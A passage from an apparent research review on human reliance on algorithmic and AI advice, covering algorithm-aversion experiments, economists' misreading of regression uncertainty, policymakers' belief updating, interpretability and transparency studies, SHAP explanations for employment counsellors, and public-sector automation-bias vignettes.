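| Experiment | What people knew about errors | Human alternative | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), no view of the model | Nothing about the model's | Self or another participant | All-or-nothing choice | Model at least as popular as the human |
| Same, after watching the model | Saw each miss | Self or another participant | All-or-nothing choice | Fewer chose the model |
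| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016), fixed model | Average error | Self | All-or-nothing choice | 32% and 47% chose the model |
| Same, adjustable by 10 percentiles | Average error | Self | Choice with room to adjust | 76% and 71% chose the model |
| Logg and colleagues, two labels | Nothing | Other people | Weight of advice | More weight for the algorithm |
| Same, choice of bonus | Nothing | Another participant, or self | All-or-nothing choice | 88%, or 66%, chose the algorithm |

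Seeing an algorithm make errors has the biggest effect on whether people prefer it. Before seeing the model perform, participants in the 2015 experiments were either indifferent or preferred it, which is consistent with what Logg and colleagues found. But Logg and colleagues also describe work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an "expert system" to a human adviser after seeing the system err.

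Nobody can observe a course's effect on one client, so an official who uses a causal forest will never see it make errors the way participants saw the admissions model make them. The official may still blame the forest when a client with a high estimated benefit stays unemployed, so aversion could depend on how well officials distinguish effects from outcomes.

People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment, as the bonus task showed. Logg and colleagues took that task from the 2015 airline experiments, so their study, in which 66% chose the algorithm, partly replicates the original. In the original, people who had no information about performance were roughly indifferent between the model and themselves. The level of preference therefore varies between samples even with the same materials, and small differences between papers deserve little weight.

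The same attitude can appear as algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion, depending on how an experiment lets people respond. Suppose an official would move 45% of the way towards a model's forecast but only 30% of the way towards a colleague's. An experiment that measures weight of advice would record algorithm appreciation. If the official instead had to choose between using only the model and using only their own judgement, they may well choose their own judgement, because they still give it more than half the weight, and this would look like algorithm aversion. The jump from 32% to 76% when people could adjust the forecasts suggests that many of those who reject a model outright would accept a mixture.

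The human adviser's expertise also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more weight to experts than to statistical methods, but in most of the label experiments the human advisers were other participants. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. Labelling the source an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert" made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave the advice. A sample that size could easily miss a modest effect, but the result fits the idea that people respond to how competent they think a source is. More worryingly, whether the advice was correct made no significant difference either.

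### What the meta-analyses add

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Pooling many experiments should average out the quirks of any one design. According to MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, coders rated each study's setting on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for a personal approach.

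People preferred AI where it seemed more capable than humans and a personal approach seemed unnecessary; otherwise, they preferred humans. In MIT Sloan's (2025) examples, people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends but often want a doctor to diagnose them, even if the AI is more accurate.

The pattern fits the 2015 results, because watching a model miss lowers its perceived capability. It also fits the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found in song-chart forecasts. Their dating experiment fits less well, because predicting whether one person will enjoy another's company seems to call for a personal approach, yet people still gave the algorithm more weight. Perceived capability alone does not easily explain why the 2015 participants who thought the model more likely to be exactly right chose it less often after watching it.

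The pooled data can't establish that the two conditions cause the preference, because coders rated whole settings, such as medicine or sales, and studies weren't randomly assigned to those settings. Medical studies may also differ from sales studies in their stakes, in who the human expert is, and in whether participants make a real decision or only state a preference. The effects of the two conditions are still good predictions to test in an experiment.

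Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer research. On average, people were mildly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues found an effect twice as large in the opposite direction. Zehnle and colleagues argue that consumers' resistance varies with the domain and with how researchers label the AI, is changing quickly, and often results from study design. An average over such different situations is a poor forecast for any one of them, and neither review is good grounds for assuming that a policy analyst will favor or resist algorithms.

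Preferring a human can also be reasonable. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish people who prefer a human despite evidence that the algorithm does better from people who prefer one without clear evidence either way. Only the first preference predictably reduces accuracy. An employment officer may be prudent to ask a colleague's opinion if she has seen no validation of a causal forest.

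When advice is good, people tend to lose accuracy by using too little of it, whatever its source. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a study in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of varying skill and confidence and used their advice less than they could have.

### Confidence after rejecting advice

Researchers who record only final answers can miss how advice affects people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems*. Each of the 440 participants had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give that player. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence, and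 saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate before making a final prediction.

The researchers produced the estimate without AI, by setting it above or below the participant's own prediction. Participants' confidence fell after they saw the estimate, and it fell further among those who rejected it. A participant could therefore have a weight of advice of zero and still become less confident.

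The larger drop in confidence among those who rejected the advice may have a simple explanation. People who move towards the advice end up disagreeing with it less than people who keep their original prediction. People who reject advice also tend to be more confident at the start, so their confidence has further to fall. Salvador reports that, among participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This is sensible, because these participants were more likely to be right when they were confident, and so had less reason to defer.

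Soleimanof and Neufeld included no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence could have come from asking people to think again. But people also answered twice in the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, and their confidence rose, from 71 to 80 out of 100 with the algorithm label and from 71 to 75 with the human one. Everyone in that experiment saw the same accurate figure, which must have confirmed some people's guesses, whereas the figure in the money game always contradicted the participant. Advice probably raises confidence when it agrees with what the person already thinks and lowers it when it doesn't.

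## How economists and policymakers read ordinary statistical results

Officials who get a regression table instead of a causal forest's estimates will misread some of it too. When researchers tested economists, doctors, data scientists and officials on ordinary statistical results, many made large errors.

### Economists and a one-variable regression

Soyer and Hogarth (2012), in *The illusion of predictability*, asked 257 academic economists to work out probabilities from a regression. The working-paper version, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the materials in full. The regression linked a payoff, $Y$, to a costly choice, $X$, much as a study might link earnings to years of schooling. Soyer and Hogarth told the economists to assume that the model was a very good approximation of the real relationship. Its estimates came from 1,000 observations:

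$$Y = 0.32 + 1.001X + e$$

Each extra unit of $X$ therefore raises the payoff by about one unit on average. This estimate is very precise, with a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067. The model's $R^2$ is 0.50, so $X$ accounts for half of the variance in payoffs.

The first question was how large $X$ must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive payoff. Going by the coefficient alone, almost any positive $X$ seems to be enough, because the expected payoff is then above zero. But individual payoffs scatter widely around the expected one. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 40.78, and the part that $X$ leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of

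$$\sqrt{40.78^2 \times (1 - 0.50)} \approx 29$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected payoff must be 1.645 of these standard deviations above zero:

$$0.32 + 1.001X = 1.645 \times 29, \quad \text{so } X \approx 47$$

At $X = 10$ the chance of a positive payoff is only about 64%, and at $X = 1$ it is 52%. Of the economists who saw these results in the usual table, 72% gave an answer below 10.

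The coefficient can be precise even when payoffs are scattered, because its standard error shrinks as the sample grows. In a one-variable regression, the standard error is roughly the residual standard deviation divided by the product of the standard deviation of $X$ and the square root of the number of observations, here $29 / (28.12 \times \sqrt{1000}) \approx 0.033$. With a hundred times as many observations, it would fall to 0.0033, but one person's payoff would be just as hard to predict.

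The second question was how large $X$ must be for a 95% chance of doing better than someone with $X = 0$. The answer is 67, higher than the first answer because the other person's payoff varies too. The third question was how likely someone with $X = 1$ was to get more than 0.936, the lower end of the coefficient's confidence interval. The answer is 51%, but 60% of those who saw the table put the chance above 80%. They seem to have read an interval for the average effect as a range for one person's payoff.

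The fourth question asked for the chance of getting more than the point estimate of 1.001, and 84% of the economists correctly answered about 50%. Soyer and Hogarth take this as a sign that the economists were paying attention, but it isn't evidence that they understood the scatter, because someone who ignored the scatter would also answer 50%.

### The same regression as a table and as a graph

One group of economists saw only the table, a second also saw a scatter plot and the residual standard deviation, and a third saw only the scatter plot. Half of each group saw a second version of the regression, with an $R^2$ of 0.25 and a residual standard deviation of 51, for which the answer to the first question is 82.

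| Format | $R^2$ | First question: answer below 10 | Second question: answer below 10 | Third question: answer above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Table | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Table and graph | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Table and graph | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Graph alone | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Graph alone | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% |

Among those who saw only the table, the error rates were about the same for both regressions, even though the right answer to the first question nearly doubled from one to the other. If people had tried to allow for the scatter and miscalculated, they should still have given larger answers when the scatter was larger, so they more likely ignored it. Adding the graph and the residual standard deviation helped only somewhat, although the residual standard deviation was the number needed for the calculation.

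The economists who saw only the graph were much more accurate than the others, though many of them complained that they could not answer without coefficients. They took about six minutes, while those who saw only the table took about eleven.

Only 9% of the 3,013 economists whom Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, and each figure in the table rests on between 30 and 49 people. The table counts only gross errors, so an economist who answered 20 when the answer was 47 is not counted as wrong. The graph worked so well partly because the model had a single explanatory variable. No single scatter plot would work as well for a ministry's regression with age, schooling and months out of work.

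Among the economists who saw a table, with or without the graph, 35% answered accurately overall. Neither academic rank nor frequent use of regression made a difference, though econometricians did better, at 51%. Only 9% of the 111 articles with linear regressions that Soyer and Hogarth sampled from leading economics journals reported the residual standard deviation, which would have helped readers.

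### Intervals for averages and intervals for people

Graphs can also mislead, depending on which kind of uncertainty they show. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an average. A 95% prediction interval shows where most individual outcomes fall, and it is usually much wider. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) found that participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals. Rescaling the graph's axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animated plots of possible outcomes reduced it more.

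The earlier research was on laypeople, but *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings in different graphs, which showed the uncertainty about the average, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Experts who saw only the uncertainty about the average significantly overestimated the effects. Showing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the results. This suggests that a ministry's analysts can show the spread of outcomes as well without making officials dismiss the finding.

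One way to express the spread is the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen person who got the treatment does better than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Soyer and Hogarth's second question was a version of this. Suppose a course raises earnings by a fifth of a standard deviation and earnings follow a normal distribution. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.23 standard deviations, so the course almost certainly raises average earnings. Yet a trained person would earn more than an untrained one only about 56% of the time. *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a blog post on the study, points out that people easily mistake confidence about a difference in averages for a claim about the full distributions.

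The same confusion can affect how people judge groups. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) reports experiments in which showing how much outcomes varied within each group made viewers less likely to attribute differences between groups to the people in them. An official who sees only that immigrants stay unemployed longer on average may expect nearly every immigrant client to stay unemployed longer, and an algorithm that reports group averages could reinforce that stereotype.

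Readers also misinterpret the p-values and significance stars in many regression tables. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 80% of methodology instructors and 90% of research psychologists got at least one of six questions wrong. That measure is strict, since someone with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would still miss at least one about three-quarters of the time. But the errors the review describes are basic, such as mistaking the p-value for the probability that there is no effect.

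### How officials update on evaluations

A policymaker usually has an opinion about a programme before reading a study of it, so researchers also need to know how far the study moves that opinion. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers. The rest were researchers or policy practitioners, the latter mostly staff of the development banks and other aid agencies.

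In the main task, participants considered a cash-transfer or school-meals programme in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects on enrolment, saw the results of two invented studies, and then assigned the probabilities again. The researchers randomly set the results above or below each person's first estimate, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or no intervals at all.

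Vivalt and Coville measured the movement in each person's average estimate in the same way as the weight of advice. Here, Bayes' rule gives the right amount of movement. If beliefs and errors follow normal distributions, the share of the distance should be

$$k = \frac{v_{\text{prior}}^2}{v_{\text{prior}}^2 + v_{\text{study}}^2}$$

where $v_{\text{prior}}$ is the standard deviation of the person's beliefs and $v_{\text{study}}$ is the study's standard error. Someone with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points should move 80% of the way towards a study with a standard error of 1 point, half of the way if the standard error is 2, and only 20% if it is 4.

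Participants moved further towards good news than bad. The difference was 17% of the distance when the most extreme answers were excluded, but only about 8%, and not significant, when the analysis kept only values of $k$ between 0 and 1. The evidence that participants paid too little attention to precision is weaker, since it was significant in only one of three tests. The measurements were also noisy, and only 55% of the values of $k$ fell between 0 and 1.

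The researchers then simulated how the typical participant would react to six new studies. The participant would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's 95% range for the true effect would be 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the Bayesian. So, if the model is right, overconfidence is a bigger problem than excessive optimism.

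In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's allocation. Wide confidence intervals lowered the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%. So participants noticed and disliked imprecision, even if they didn't adjust their beliefs as much as they should have.

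In Vivalt and Coville's study, policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they updated their beliefs, but the sample included so few policymakers that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that presentation is part of the problem. Participants said how many tokens they would pay for a study's results, then guessed a programme's effect to earn a bonus.

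| How the offer described the study's precision | Average bid for the most precise study | Average bid for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Equivalent 99% confidence interval | 24.0 | 18.5 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Bids a Bayesian would make | 39.8 | 4.9 |

The workers paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval containing the same information. Sample sizes helped them tell precise studies from imprecise ones, though their bids still varied much less than a Bayesian's would.

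Officials seem to understand sample sizes too. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found, in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, that mayors would pay to learn evaluation results, changed their beliefs in response, and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also preferred larger studies, and ones from places like their own. But they did not prefer experiments to observational studies, even though differences in motivation between the groups being compared can distort observational results.

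### Local experts and unwelcome results

Officials may also set a precise estimate aside because they trust another source more. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in the evidence and recommendations behind them. Policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation came from the same country. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points. The sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops, according to World Bank slides on the study.

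This preference can be reasonable, since a programme that worked in one country may fail in another. But it makes algorithm aversion harder to study, because an official who rejects a causal forest's estimate when a colleague disagrees might have rejected a published trial's result for the same reason.

Researchers disagree about how readily officials change their beliefs. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are highly averse to doing so, and cites an earlier version of Vivalt and Coville's work in support. Yet in the 2023 version, the typical participant changed their beliefs more than the imprecise new results justified. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers were too optimistic about a widely used intervention. After learning that it didn't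 work, they revised their views but also became less interested in running experiments. A disappointing result may therefore change what officials believe about a programme and make them less willing to test the next one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one client's estimate

An official who sees an effect estimate for one client faces both kinds of uncertainty. In the invented employment office example, the course lowers the shop worker's estimated chance of being out of work from 60% to 40%. The regression's average effect of 8 points had a standard error of 2 points. If the shop worker's 20-point estimate were based on a sixteenth as many people, its standard error would be about four times as large, or 8 points, and its 95% interval would run from about 4 to 36 points. If the clerk's 10-point estimate is equally imprecise, the official can't tell from the data which of the two would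 gain more.

More data would narrow those intervals, but the outcome for one person would stay uncertain. Suppose the effect for clients like the shop worker is exactly 20 points, so that 60 of every 100 find work after taking the course and 40 would have found it without the course. If the course harms nobody, it helps 20 of the 100 and makes no difference to the other 80. An official who takes a precise 20-point estimate to mean that the course will work for this client makes the same mistake as the economists in Soyer and Hogarth's study.

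The standard error also determines how far the official should follow the estimate. Suppose the official reasonably believes that effects vary around an average of 8 points with a standard deviation of 6. By the formula above, if the estimate is 20 with a standard error of 8, the official should move 36% of the way from 8 to 20, to about 12 points. If the standard error is 3, the official should move 80% of the way, to about 18. An official who sees only "20 points" can't tell these cases apart. That is a good reason to show some measure of confidence, as Swiss researchers did when they grouped estimates for caseworkers by statistical confidence.

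A regression with added terms for age and schooling has the same two problems. If one group gets a table with standard errors and the other gets a causal forest's estimates without them, a difference in how much the groups rely on the estimates could come entirely from the missing standard errors. An experimenter can avoid this by varying the uncertainty display separately from the name of the method.

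## Apartment-price experiments on visible and hidden regression models

Many proposals for improving how people rely on models involve showing them how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's coefficients helps people accept its good predictions and reject its bad ones, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Visible coefficients helped people anticipate the predictions of a simple model, but in three of the experiments they made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

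### Four displays of the same predictions

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its distance from the subway, and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One version of the model used only two of these facts:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

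The other version used all eight. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price, so there were four displays. A fifth group had no model. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price each time. They then saw twelve more without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which led the model to overprice them.

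| Experiment | Participants | Guessing the model's predictions | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Best with two visible coefficients | No significant difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
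| 3. Own estimates first | 1,000 | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, unless warned |

The column on following the model compares two visible coefficients with eight hidden ones, which was the comparison the researchers had planned.

### Anticipating the model and following it

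People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. Most people can probably work out $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot in their heads, but not a sum with eight terms.

Understanding the simple model didn't make people follow it more closely. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference (about 4% of the average predicted price) in how far people strayed from the model's predictions, so a large effect is unlikely. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but would have done better still by simply accepting its predictions.

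A weakness of the planned comparison is that it changes both the visibility and the number of coefficients. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated the two in the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients strayed slightly but significantly further from the model (p = 0.016). In the third experiment, visibility significantly affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), but judging by the signs of the test statistics, people who saw the coefficients moved further towards the model. The effect of visibility was therefore not consistent across the two experiments.

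In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who saw a model with two visible coefficients made first estimates that were closer to its predictions, probably because they had picked up the formula from earlier apartments. Their first estimates were therefore not independent of the advice, a problem that affects any study of this kind. In the full experiment, the researchers collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model.

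### Missed errors on unusual apartments

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two-input version predicts $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no real price, but people without a model valued it lower than people who had a model.

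Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not, in the first experiment (p = 0.003) and the second (p < 0.001). The number of bedrooms was on the screen throughout, like the accurate gauges in Skitka's flight simulator.

The evidence from the other unusual apartment is less clear. This real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. Showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the prediction, yet the estimates of people who saw them were further from the sale price. These results are hard to reconcile, since an estimate further from an inflated prediction is usually closer to the sale price. Participants with a model did worse on this apartment than those without one.

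Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible coefficients might make an error harder to notice. One is information overload, since people busy with numbers may not notice that the apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, in which an earlier figure pulls later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who saw two coefficients guessed the model's inflated figure quite accurately. Those who saw none guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this low guess then helped them estimate the price.

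In the third experiment, people instead saw their own first estimate of the price, and the model's visibility no longer affected how well they corrected it. This result fits the anchoring explanation. It also fits the overload explanation, because participants had already looked at each apartment without any coefficients to distract them.

### What a warning changed

The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could no longer anchor them. It used only the two-input model and two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that this combination was unusual and asking them to take it into account.

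Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less (p < 0.001 for both apartments), so anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction can't fully explain the effect. The message made people correct the model more. With it, seeing the coefficients made no detectable difference for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For the other apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, people who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

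"Overload" seems a strong word for a display with two coefficients. Inattention is probably the better explanation, though people may also have accepted the high price because the coefficients tied it to the extra bathrooms. That second explanation fits less well because the coefficients were still on the screen when the warning appeared, and the effect disappeared anyway for one of the apartments.

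An employment office could likewise flag clients whose records are unlike most in the data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases. Their own warning was easier to get right because they wrote it for apartments they had designed to be unusual. An automatic warning would miss some odd cases and flag some ordinary ones, and officials who saw many false alarms might start to ignore it. It also can't help with errors that have no visible cause. The pricing model undervalued one ordinary three-bedroom apartment by $560,000, more than its error on the real one-bedroom apartment.

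The researchers could design these traps only because they could read the coefficients and see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Visible coefficients can therefore help an analyst who has time to look for a model's weaknesses, even if they distract someone who is pricing one apartment after another.

The hidden model was also a linear regression, with the same predictions as the visible one, and the display labeled both a "model". The experiments therefore isolate the effect of visibility and don't test how people treat machine learning. But they matter for any comparison between a regression table and a causal forest, because if officials accepted more errors from the table, the visible coefficients alone might be the reason. The participants were also laypeople, who are less used to coefficients than policy analysts are, and they received the same payment however accurate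 they were.

### Simple methods that disappoint people

Seeing how a model works can also change how good people think it is. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 509 people forecast demand for ten products from ten periods of past sales. Everyone then received the same forecasts from an algorithm and could revise their own. One group learned nothing about the method. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the ten periods, and a third received an explanation of a neural network that gave the same forecasts.

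| What people learned about the method | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 49% | 111 |
| It is an average | 6.4 | 36% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.6 | 56% | 107 |

The people who understood the method best relied on it least. This made their forecasts worse, because demand varied randomly around a constant level and the average was the best available forecast. The algorithm's error was 66 units, so all three groups would have made more accurate forecasts by relying on it more.

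Their caution may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them that demand had no trend, and an average forecasts badly when demand is rising or falling. The journal version of the paper, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), added a second experiment in which participants knew that demand fluctuated around a constant level. The more complex method in this experiment was a linear regression that checked for a trend. The three groups gave the advice similar weight, which suggests that people object to a simple method mainly when it seems too simple for the task.

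In both experiments, people who rated the algorithm as too simple relied on it less, while those who rated it as too complex did not. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because participants rated the algorithm after their final forecasts. Some who had ignored it may have justified doing so by calling it too simple.

An analyst who thinks a regression is too crude to show who gains from a training course might discount its estimates but accept the same figures from a causal forest. That would be a real difference in how people treat the two methods, but it would come from beliefs about what the task requires. It could disappear if the analyst learned that the regression was adequate for that course.

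### What people associate with "AI" and "statistical model"

The name of a system affects what people think of it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants about a "sophisticated statistical model", while other researchers have called similar systems "algorithms", "computer programs" or "artificial intelligence". In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) compared ten such terms, showing each participant only one.

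In their first study, 397 participants thought "artificial intelligence" more capable in general than a "sophisticated statistical model", an "algorithm" or "machine learning". But when they judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, their answers varied greatly with the type of task and did not differ significantly between terms.

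The second study, with 622 people, used short stories in which a system either assigned maintenance work to employees or evaluated their performance. Participants rated the "sophisticated statistical model" as the fairest and most trustworthy of the six systems for evaluating performance but the lowest for assigning work, so the effect of a term appears to depend on the task.

The study also partly repeated earlier research by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four terms, including "algorithm", participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. However, each combination of term and task had only about 44 participants, so chance could have determined whether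 the difference was significant for some terms.

These studies measured people's opinions of a model but not how much they relied on it. The first apartment experiment measured both. People shown a model with two visible coefficients reported more confidence in it than people shown one with eight hidden coefficients, but they followed it no more closely.

### Explanations that people read as causes

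Participants in the apartment experiments read that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000". This coefficient only describes how prices differ between apartments, and those with more bathrooms usually differ in other ways too. Adding a bathroom to an apartment may therefore not raise its price by $350,000, although a reader could naturally conclude that it would.

A black-box model has no such coefficients to show, so developers often add an explanation of each prediction. SHAP, a popular tool, divides a prediction among the model's inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

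Suppose a model's average prediction of long-term unemployment is 30%. Knowing only that a client is over 56 raises it to 50%, knowing only that the client has had a long spell out of work before raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. Age adds 20 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Past unemployment adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25. Together they account for the 40 points between the average prediction and this client's.

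These values describe the model, and they depend on which other inputs it uses. If the developers added years since leaving school, which closely tracks age, the value assigned to age could be split between the two inputs. Age might then drop off a list of the most important inputs even though it mattered as much as before. A value of 15 points for age also does not mean that being older causes unemployment.

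Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, studied how employment counsellors use such explanations in a field experiment at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. A machine-learning model rated each newly registered client's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors saw the rating, could keep or change it, and then stated their confidence in the final rating on a five-point scale. Counsellors in three job centres also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked as most important, while those in three others did not.

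The researchers expected counsellors to be more confident when the explanation matched their own ideas about what causes long-term unemployment. They inferred those ideas from the counsellors' final ratings, which were most strongly related to seven characteristics, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They compared cases in which at least four of SHAP's six inputs were among these seven with cases in which none were. The difference in confidence between the two kinds of case was 0.28 points larger in the centres that showed explanations. The figure fell to 0.03 when the comparison group also included cases with one or two matching inputs.

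This would be a subtle form of selective adherence. If two clients had equally accurate ratings, the counsellor would feel surer about the client whose explanation fitted a stereotype, for instance about age, and might give that client the last training place.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported 1% significance level suggests, because Wan and colleagues assigned whole job centres to the two conditions but based their randomisation test on individual cases. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on centres could never give a p-value below 0.05. The researchers argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain the effect, because it grew as the contrast in matching inputs grew. That is a reasonable point, but six centres are still very few.

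The beliefs attributed to the counsellors are also uncertain, because the counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's. The researchers did not ask whether counsellors read the explanations as causes, or measure whether the extra confidence made decisions worse. Their causal account is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that people feel surer when a list contains familiar items.

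More recent experiments have measured whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Text explanations most often misled people without experience of AI, who switched to wrong suggestions 73.3% of the time. Bar charts most often misled people with experience, who did so 59.0% of the time. Experienced participants were no better at accepting good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 47.1% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those without experience.

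*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people given explanations in ordinary language were slightly more likely to follow correct advice or override wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and the difference was not significant. The gain must therefore have come from cases in which the AI was right, so it would shrink if the AI were wrong more often.

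## Officials advised by an algorithm or by a human expert

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared the influence of algorithmic and human advice in three vignette experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided invented cases with the help of a prediction, which the researchers attributed at random to an algorithm or a human expert. The study of employment counsellors who saw SHAP explanations had no human adviser, so it could not make this comparison.

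### Contradicted predictions about teachers

In each case, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. If people have an automation bias, they should follow the prediction more often when they believe an algorithm, rather than a human expert, made it.

| Study | Participants | More reliance on the algorithm than on the expert? | More reliance when advice matched a stereotype? |
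|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No significant difference | Yes, with no significant difference between sources |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No significant difference | No significant pattern |

In the second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

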